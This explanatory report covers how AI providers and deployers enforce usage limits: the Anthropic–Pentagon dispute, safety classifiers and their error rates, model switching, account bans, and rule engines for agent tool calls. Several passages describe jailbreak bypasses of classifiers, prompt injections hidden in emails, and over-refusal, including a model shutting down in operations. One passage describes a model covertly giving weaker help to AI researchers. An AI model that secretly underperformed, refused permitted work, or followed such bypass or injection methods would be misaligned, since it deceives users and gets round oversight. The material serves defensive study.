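The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic had loosened its rules for the Department, and by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Two prohibitions remained, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans.

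In autumn 2025 the Department demanded that Anthropic remove all restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

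The Department argues that the law should set the limits on military action and that no supplier should have a veto. It also argued in court that, after Anthropic's public criticism, it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models. Anthropic accepted that the Department makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

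The reliability argument is about intended use in the ordinary sense, since a manufacturer declines to sell a product for a job it thinks the product can't do safely. The surveillance argument fits that description less easily, because part of Anthropic's objection was that Claude might do the job too well. On that point the company was asking for a stricter limit than the law imposes, and the Department had a stronger claim that elected lawmakers should decide.

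Courts have split on Anthropic's retaliation claim. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its views. The court struck down one designation. It also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

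On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Until a court changes the September ruling, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

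No runtime check enforced the two contested limits. The California court found that they were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Department used Claude. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the system could not intervene. This weakens the idea that the usage policy itself could halt an operation, but a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model still could. The refusals at the public health agency show that the appeals court's worry was plausible.

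### Which clauses a runtime check could test

Some clauses concern data the product handles, such as an image or a machine's speed. Others depend on who the user is, what someone else agreed to, or what happens afterwards.

| Clause | What a check needs to know | Can software in the product test it? |
|---|---|---|
| No sexually explicit content (Anthropic) | What the answer depicts | Yes, with some errors |
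| Tell users that they are dealing with AI (Anthropic) | Whether the notice appeared | Yes |
| Keep equipment within safe limits (Anthropic) | The value in each command | Yes, in an independent controller |
| Review before refusing a claim (both) | Whether a qualified person reviewed it properly | Partly: it can require an approval, but not careful reading |
| Approval for national security use (OpenAI) | Who the customer is and what OpenAI approved | Partly: an undeclared customer looks like any other |
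| Security testing only with authorisation (Anthropic) | What the system's owner agreed to | Not from the prompt |
| No tracking of people without consent (Anthropic) | Whether the person agreed | Not from the prompt |
| No networks of sites posing as independent sources (Anthropic) | Who runs the other sites | Rarely: each page can look like ordinary web copy |
| No training of rival models (OpenAI) | What the customer does with the answers later | Rarely: heavy use can raise suspicion |

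A clause can move up this table if someone supplies the missing fact. A company that stores signed consent forms can set its policy engine to check for a person's form before an agent tracks them. It can also check a professional register to confirm that a reviewer holds a licence, but the register won't show whether the reviewer opened the file.

The deployer often has these facts when the provider does not. The insurer's gateway can compare $2,500 with the $4,000 in its claims database. Anthropic sees those figures only if they appear in the text sent to Claude. It would then have to work out that the text concerns a real claim and that no claims handler will check the result.

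## Screening prompts and answers, and acting against accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI often have only the text of a conversation to go on, so they run classifiers, which are models that score a prompt or an answer for a category of prohibited content. To build one, a company defines the category, trains or prompts a model to apply the definition, sets a threshold for the score, and decides what happens to text that scores above it. Classifiers miss some prohibited content and flag some permitted content, so the companies also review logs afterwards and act against accounts.

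### Defining the category

In 2025 Anthropic built a classifier to stop its Claude Opus 4 model from helping with biological weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic started with a "constitution", a list of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but are relevant to the threat. It used this list to generate artificial prompts and answers of each type, then trained a language model on them to block the harmful exchanges.

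Cybersecurity is harder to divide up, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the flaws or exploit them. For Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic trained its classifiers to distinguish four classes of request. ("Dual use" means useful for both harm and legitimate work.)

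| Class | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them; writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
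| Benign | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs | Allow |

The second class includes the daily work of security professionals, whose authorisation a classifier can't confirm from the prompt.

### Computing a score

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a newer Anthropic system, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations, the numbers that the main model computes internally as it writes. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe calculates

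score = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, W and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The system averages over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one pair of open models, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

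If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, before σ is applied:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The two classifiers work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Both score the answer in light of the question, since "Double the amount" could be advice about a cake or a toxin. They keep scoring while the model writes, so the system can stop an answer before it is finished.

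### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate requests. In a two-stage system, the first threshold can be low because a flag there only sends the exchange to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues' probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's thresholds to block many requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it is much larger than in any earlier launch. At first, Anthropic blocked almost every biology query. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), it then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Much of the excess blocking therefore came from a crude definition, which a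 company can fix without accepting more risk. The new classifier still blocks much professional work in virology and drug development.

Determined users have bypassed such classifiers, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June 2026, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide margin and reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent blocks than on Opus 5.

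### Classifiers that read the deployer's own policy

A classifier covers only the categories it was trained on. A shop that wants its support assistant to refuse algebra problems can't expect Anthropic to build a classifier for that, but the shop could use a model that reads a written policy at runtime. OpenAI released two such models, together called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and anyone can download them.

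OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the deployer supplies a policy with its own categories, definitions and thresholds. gpt-oss-safeguard reads this policy together with a user's message, an answer or a whole chat, reasons in text, and returns a label. If the shop starts selling maths textbooks, it only has to edit the policy, whereas a trained classifier would need new examples and another round of training.

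This flexibility reduces accuracy and speed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model had to apply several policies to each text at once. OpenAI counted a result as correct only if every label was right.

| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
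| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, a general model | 43.2% |

These scores look worse than they are. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. A shop with a single policy should expect better than 46.3%, but how much better depends on the policy. On an older public test of content moderation, both versions reached an F1 score of 82.9%. (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct.)

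OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to run on all traffic. Trained classifiers are therefore better for a few severe categories that a provider must check everywhere, while policy-reading models like gpt-oss-safeguard suit a single deployer's narrow or changing limits.

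According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers first determine whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides which prohibited category, if any, the answer falls into, and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, a classifier that reads activations can also pause the answer on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to resume it.

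### Published error rates and costs

Anthropic has published the most detailed comparison. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it reported that its first practical system needed 23.7% more computing than the unprotected model and refused an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
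|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. The last generation added about 24% to the cost of running a model, while the newest system would add less than 1%. Refusals fell less than the researchers' headline comparison suggests. They compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with an earlier 0.38%, but their own table gives the last generation a rate of only 0.073%, and the newest system refuses slightly more often than the system immediately before it.

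The evidence on bypasses is more limited. Testers counted a technique as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found one such technique against the newest system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the previous system's rate they would have expected about two, so the difference could easily be chance. The number of bypasses per attempt also doesn't measure the share of violating requests a provider catches. The researchers came closer to measuring that share with about 7,000 recorded attacks, roughly 1.4% of which succeeded against the probe alone. However, those attackers had not been adapting to the probe, whereas a real opponent would.

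SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's biology safeguards for missed refusals and for refusals of benign requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. SecureBio also counted the model's own evasive answers as refusals, so these figures cover the whole product.

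SC Media reports that, in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, the safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them. When an automated attacker could take up to 400 turns and go back after each block, 5.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful bypass on more realistic ones.

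A false-refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests it was measured on. Most ordinary requests are nowhere near a prohibited category, so Anthropic's 0.05% averages in many people the classifier will never affect. A biologist's false-refusal rate will be closer to SecureBio's 4.7%, or much higher on a model with a wide safety margin.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Let p be the share of requests that violate the policy, t the share of violations that the classifier detects, and f the share of legitimate requests that it flags by mistake. Then

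share of flags that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one request in 10,000 violates the policy, and a classifier detects 95% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests. Among a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 violations and about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests. Only 95 of roughly 1,095 flags, or about 9%, would be correct.

| Violating requests (p) | Detection rate (t) | False-alarm rate (f) | Correct flags |
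|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |

Perfect detection barely changes the share of flags that are correct, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to about half. In the last row, the same classifier's flags are far more reliable because violations are more common, which is why it helps to look at accounts already under suspicion.

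If a provider closed an account after every flag in the first example, about ten of every eleven closures would affect an innocent customer. A single flag therefore justifies only a response that does little harm if the flag is wrong.

### Passing a request to a weaker model

One such response is to let a less capable model answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, sets out what happens on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2:

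| Flagged request | Response |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Some technical work on building frontier language models | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Block, with no other model |

In Anthropic's apps, the switch is automatic. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation. Opus has its own classifiers, which may also block the request.

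The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It limits these charges to the categories with the fewest false positives.

Developers who use Fable through the API, the interface for other companies' software, have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a technically successful response with a code for why the model stopped. An application that doesn't check the code might show its customer an empty reply.

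According to early Anthropic data reported by the security company SOCRadar, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch. Nearly 5% of sessions could therefore have involved one, far above the 0.05% of requests in Cunningham and colleagues' study. However, the units differ, and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects with a wider margin.

In one category, Anthropic originally had Fable give less effective help without telling the user, when it detected work on frontier language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, as Willison recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A hidden response gives an attacker less to learn from, but a legitimate user who receives a poor answer can't tell that a classifier caused it, so they have no reason to report the error.

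OpenAI used a similar method in early 2026 for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. The restriction generally applied to the account, though OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. Users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI says it can also keep a higher-risk account on GPT-6 Astra but make the model refuse most dual-use cyber work.

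Switching to a weaker model helps only where the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. It makes sense for complex cyberattacks, but not for fraudulent letters, which a weaker model can also write well.

### Reviewing accounts after the fact

Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests. OpenAI notes that a user can combine steps that are each permissible, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful project. Reviewing stored logs can reveal such patterns. Anthropic says its offline monitors can perform better than its live classifiers because they don't have to keep up with a conversation, although they can't stop an answer. They also help Anthropic estimate how often the live classifiers fail or block legitimate work.

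OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a romance scam against Indonesian men, very likely run from Cambodia. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scammers had asked ChatGPT to translate messages between supervisors and staff, analyse financial accounts and help maintain a website. Many of those requests would look like office work on their own. But the scammers also had it produce daily reports with a "kill" value for each victim, meaning the sum they hoped to extract, and at least one user gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice.

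The same report covers a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. OpenAI learned of this only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on the campaign.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two more groups of banned accounts, both probably in China. One wrote posts that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found that most of the posts drew little or no response. It was judging political content about its own industry, but said it banned the accounts for covert manipulation, not for their opinions. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, and these users had already evaded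 that restriction by disguising their location, so banning their accounts might not keep them out for long. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced more bans, against accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

These cases are good evidence that log review finds misuse single-message checks would probably miss. They can't show how much misuse OpenAI overlooks, because they include only the operations it found. OpenAI also cautions that much of its evidence on the scams' impact comes from the scammers' own prompts, and that it could not verify their claims about their earnings.

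### Warnings, suspensions and appeals

OpenAI limits API access to its most cyber-capable models after suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the consequences depend partly on whether the deployer sends a "safety identifier", a code that distinguishes one end user from another. If the deployer does, OpenAI can suspend a single user after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation, so a shop that runs its assistant on one of these models could lose the assistant because of one customer.

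The page refers to a seven-day restriction, and customers who believe OpenAI has made a mistake can ask its support team to restore access sooner. Losing a support assistant for a week is a heavy penalty for a false alarm, which is a good reason to wait for more than one flag. But repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem. A security researcher does similar work every day, so a classifier that wrongly flags it once will probably do so again. A human reviewer can spot this kind of error if the logs contain enough context.

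### Keeping the data that review needs

An investigator can't connect a scammer's requests over several weeks if the provider deletes each one after answering it. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI keeps none of their prompts or answers. For these customers, OpenAI adds checks that can stop individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. It can still limit the user or organisation if suspicious activity passes a threshold.

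Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. Some independent evaluators responded by withholding their proprietary test prompts. Several could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A law firm or hospital that can't accept this retention period for its confidential files may have to use a less capable model.

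## Checking an agent's actions against fixed rules

Fixed rules are conditions written in code or a policy language. A rule for the $75 refund limit only has to compare two numbers, whereas a classifier has to estimate what a text is about.

### From tool call to decision

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway and a policy engine for agents as part of a service called Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how they work with a refund tool. For the shop's $89 request, the sequence would be:

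1. The agent proposes a call to `request_refund`, with the order number and the amount, 89.
2. The gateway intercepts the call. It also receives a token from the login system with facts about the signed-in user, such as a username and a role.
3. The gateway combines the two into an authorisation request with four parts: the user, the action, the gateway itself and the call's arguments.
4. The policy engine evaluates its rules against this request and returns "allow" or "deny".
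5. The gateway passes an allowed call on to the tool and refuses a denied one.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for putting these checks in the gateway rather than in each tool's code, because a company with many tools would struggle to audit them all.

When the agent requests a list of its tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the rules would always deny. If the shop never lets its support agent delete accounts, the list doesn't include the deletion tool.

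A shop can test new rules in a log-only mode, where the engine records its decisions without enforcing them. After a week, the shop could see which legitimate refunds the rules would have blocked.

### The refund rule in Cedar

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access decisions. Each rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`. It then specifies who is acting (the principal), which action they want to take, which resource they want to use, and under what conditions the rule applies. The shop's limit would look like this:

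```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___request_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 75 };
```

The `principal` line accepts any signed-in user. The `action` line names the refund tool, and the `resource` line names the shop's gateway. `context.input` holds the arguments of the tool call, so the last line compares the requested amount, in whole dollars, with 75.

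Suppose the shop also has a `forbid` rule, adapted from one of AWS's examples, that blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out how the engine combines rules:

- If any `forbid` rule applies, the decision is "deny".
- If no `forbid` rule applies and at least one `permit` rule does, the decision is "allow".
- If no rule applies, the decision is "deny".

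| | $60, recent order | $89, recent order | $60, order 120 days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the `permit` rule apply? | Yes: 60 ≤ 75 | No: 89 > 75 | Yes: 60 ≤ 75 |
| Does the `forbid` rule apply? | No | No | Yes |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Deny |

The engine denies the $89 refund because no rule permits it. Refusal by default is safer than the approach in Agentao, where a call that no rule covers can run. If the shop adds a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool until someone notices and writes one.

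An exception to a `forbid` rule does not grant permission. The shop could exempt Gold customers from the 90-day rule with an `unless` clause, but an $89 refund to a Gold customer would still fail because the only `permit` rule allows refunds only up to $75.

The engine applies a rule exactly as written, even if its author meant something else. AWS describes one example rule as a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule itself tests for `amount < 500`, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

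Software can find some other mistakes before a rule takes effect. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so an analysis program can translate a set of rules into mathematical formulas and search for contradictions. In AWS's example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The second rule cancels the first completely, and the analysis reports the conflict. It can also report whether an edit makes the rules looser or stricter, but it can't detect that an author wrote "less than" when they meant "at most".

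A rule's reliability also depends on where its facts come from. AWS points out that a customer's tier comes from the login token, which the model cannot alter, whereas the tool's arguments come from the model. That doesn't weaken the $75 rule, because the engine checks the same amount that the tool will pay. The 90-day rule is weaker, because in AWS's version the order date is an argument of the refund call and may be only what the customer typed.

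### Two $60 refunds on one order

Suppose a customer with a $120 order asks for a $60 refund and later asks for the other $60. If the shop intends its limit to cover the whole order, an employee should decide on the second refund. The Cedar rule allows both because each is below the $75 limit. As InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains, Cedar returns the same decision for the same request regardless of what happened before.

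Dogwood is AWS's extension of Cedar for rules about sequences. Every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, but Dogwood can also test whether an earlier event took place, count events, or add up amounts. The shop could add a rule with this meaning:

forbid a refund if the refunds requested for this order in the last 24 hours, including this one, come to more than 75

The first request brings the total to 60, so the rule does not apply. The second brings it to 120, and the engine blocks the request.

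Whoever writes a rule that caps a total has to choose which events to add up. InfoQ describes a $5,000 cap on transfers and an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

A rule can also use the session's history to check the order date. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that allows a transfer only to an account the agent looked up earlier in the session. Similarly, the shop could require the date in the refund call to match the date its order-lookup tool returned.

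However, Dogwood's history in AgentCore covers only one session. The program that calls the gateway chooses the session's ID, and a new session starts from zero, so AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. A customer could also get past it without trying, by starting a new chat the next week. AWS's *Temporal policies* also gives 24 hours as the longest period a condition can cover.

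A more durable remedy is a rule that reads the total from the shop's own records:

allow if (amount already refunded on this order + amount requested) ≤ 75

The first refund brings the total to $60, so the tool pays it and the shop's database records the amount. The second would bring the total to $120, so the check blocks it, whether the customer asks a minute or a month later. A plain Cedar rule can't look up this total because the only tool data it can use is the call's own inputs, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. The shop would have to write the check in its own code, either in front of the refund tool or inside it.

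If two refund requests arrive together, both checks may read a refunded total of 0 before either refund is recorded in the database. The tool can prevent this by checking the total and recording the new refund in a single database step.

| Rule | Both refunds in one chat | A week apart | At the same moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 per call | Pays both | Pays both | Pays both |
| Session total, adding up requests | Stops the second | Pays both | Stops the second |
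| Stored total, read before the call | Stops the second | Stops the second | May pay both |
| Stored total, checked and updated in one step | Stops the second | Stops the second | Stops the second |

The option in the last row puts the limit back into the tool's code, where AWS says limits are harder to manage. That seems a minor drawback for a single refund tool. Dogwood's rules also have a drawback, because the analysis that finds contradictions in Cedar rules does not work on conditions about history.

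Calls other than refunds also need rules on combinations. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested rules on 20 scenarios, some with a single call and some with several. One risky combination was reading sensitive data and then using the network. The complete rules classified all 20 scenarios correctly, but accuracy fell substantially without the rules on combinations and those on tools that behave differently from their descriptions. With only 20 scenarios, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the rules would work elsewhere.

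### Four checks on an airline agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how checks against stored records affect an agent's work. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The agent has a written policy to follow, but the tools do not enforce it. For instance, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even if the policy forbids it.

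A run succeeds if the airline's database is correct at the end. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that no tool had reported an error.

The researchers wrote four checks in ordinary code. Each one takes the proposed call and the current database as input, and either allows the call or rejects it and gives the agent a reason. The researchers also compared each rejected call with a correct solution to the task, and counted the rejection as wrong if the solution included that call.

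| Check | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that is not eligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Mispricing free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

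The agent attempted 50 tasks five times each. Without the checks it succeeded in 29.6% of the 250 runs, and with them in 42.0%. A repeat with 750 runs on the same tasks gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent was also more consistent with the checks, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

Blocking an agent's calls can help it finish its work. Once the tool has cancelled the wrong booking, the run has usually failed without the agent detecting the error. A rejected call leaves the database unchanged and returns a reason, so the agent can try something else or refuse the customer's request. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In tests with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, the agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with the checks and at most once in 16 without them. A stricter prompt would not have helped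 much, because the agent already had the rule but was relying on false information.

The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block. They did not test whether a more forceful prompt would fix the failures that involve no deception. A block also does not always lead to recovery. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

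Almost all of the benefit came from the cancellation check. The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42, and in a separate comparison, removing it raised success by 3 percentage points. A fixed rule that contains a mistake repeats it every time, so a company should audit each rule's rejections separately. The checks add little when the tools already enforce the policy. On eight retail tasks with such tools, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the checks. That difference could be chance, although a bug in one of the checks explains much of it.

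The main result comes from gpt-4o-mini, an old and weak model that OpenAI released in 2024 and that failed most runs even with the checks. With the checks, gpt-5.2's success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once, and the statistical range for the gain is from almost zero to about 21 points. The newer model still broke the rules, but less often, with the checks rejecting calls in 43 of 250 runs, compared with 83 for gpt-4o-mini. The gain could be smaller on current models because GPT-5.2 is several versions behind GPT-6 Astra, but a correct check would still block the violations that remain.

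### Agents whose tasks vary

The shop can use the same refund rule in every conversation, but a general office assistant needs different limits for different requests. Sending an email is necessary if the user asks the assistant to update a colleague, but suspicious if the user asked only for a summary of unread messages. A rule that allows email in both cases leaves an opening for prompt injection, and a rule that forbids it makes the assistant much less useful.

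*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls against a separate list of rules for each task. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the matching calls. Progent blocks a call that matches no rule and returns an error, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. A language model drafts the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

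In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

| What the agent learns | What happens to the rules |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The agent may search for that email |
| The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | The agent may also read email and post to Slack, once someone approves |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | The agent may post only to "alice"; no approval needed |
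| One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | No change, unless someone approves adding the email tool |

A program called an SMT solver compares the old and new rules and can prove whether the new ones allow anything the old ones did not. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but someone must approve any that add permissions. An attacker who compromises the model that drafts the rules therefore still can't expand the agent's permissions without that approval. In the researchers' tests, about 6% of changes needed approval.

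Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in emails, web pages and other tool results. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that Progent does nothing about harmful text in the agent's answers. It also warns that malicious tool results might cause an update that loosens the rules. The approval step is a good defence against this if the approver is attentive, but Progent also has a setting that approves every such update automatically.

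Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, give the rules more information about the context of a call. Their system converts the situation into a set of records, each with a limited number of possible values. Ordinary software fills in some of them, such as whether the task permits this tool or whether the agent is still waiting for a user's approval. A language model fills in others by choosing from a fixed list, for example whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. ActGov then applies three kinds of rules to the records:

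- task permissions, which limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request requires;
- hard invariants, which hold for every task, such as a ban on sending data out because of an instruction in untrusted content;
- procedural obligations, which set conditions that the agent must meet first, for instance when the origin of an argument is uncertain.

Before deployment, a solver searches every combination of record values for one in which the rules would violate a stated safety condition. The developers deploy the rules only if the solver finds none. A search that finds none proves that the rules meet those conditions, but not that the language model will fill in the records correctly. If the model labels a stranger's bank details as the user's own, the rules will produce the wrong result.

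Zhang and colleagues compared the two systems on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with less predictable tasks. In AgentDyn, the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties while ignoring malicious ones. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding |
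|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, with rules made for the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

"Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack. On AgentDojo, Progent completed more tasks than ActGov with this model but fewer with the other three. On AgentDyn, ActGov was well ahead with all four. ActGov had an advantage because the researchers had refined its rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested on the other half. GPT-5.5 proposed the rule changes, and people reviewed them.

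### Rigidity and meaning

The last row of that table supports the common objection that fixed rules are too rigid. With rules made for other tasks, ActGov stopped every attack but let the agent complete only 10% of AgentDyn's legitimate tasks. The shop's rule has the same fault on a smaller scale. It blocks an $89 refund whether the kettle arrived in pieces or the customer just didn't like it. AgentCore's engine, like Google Cloud's, cannot refer the refund to an employee.

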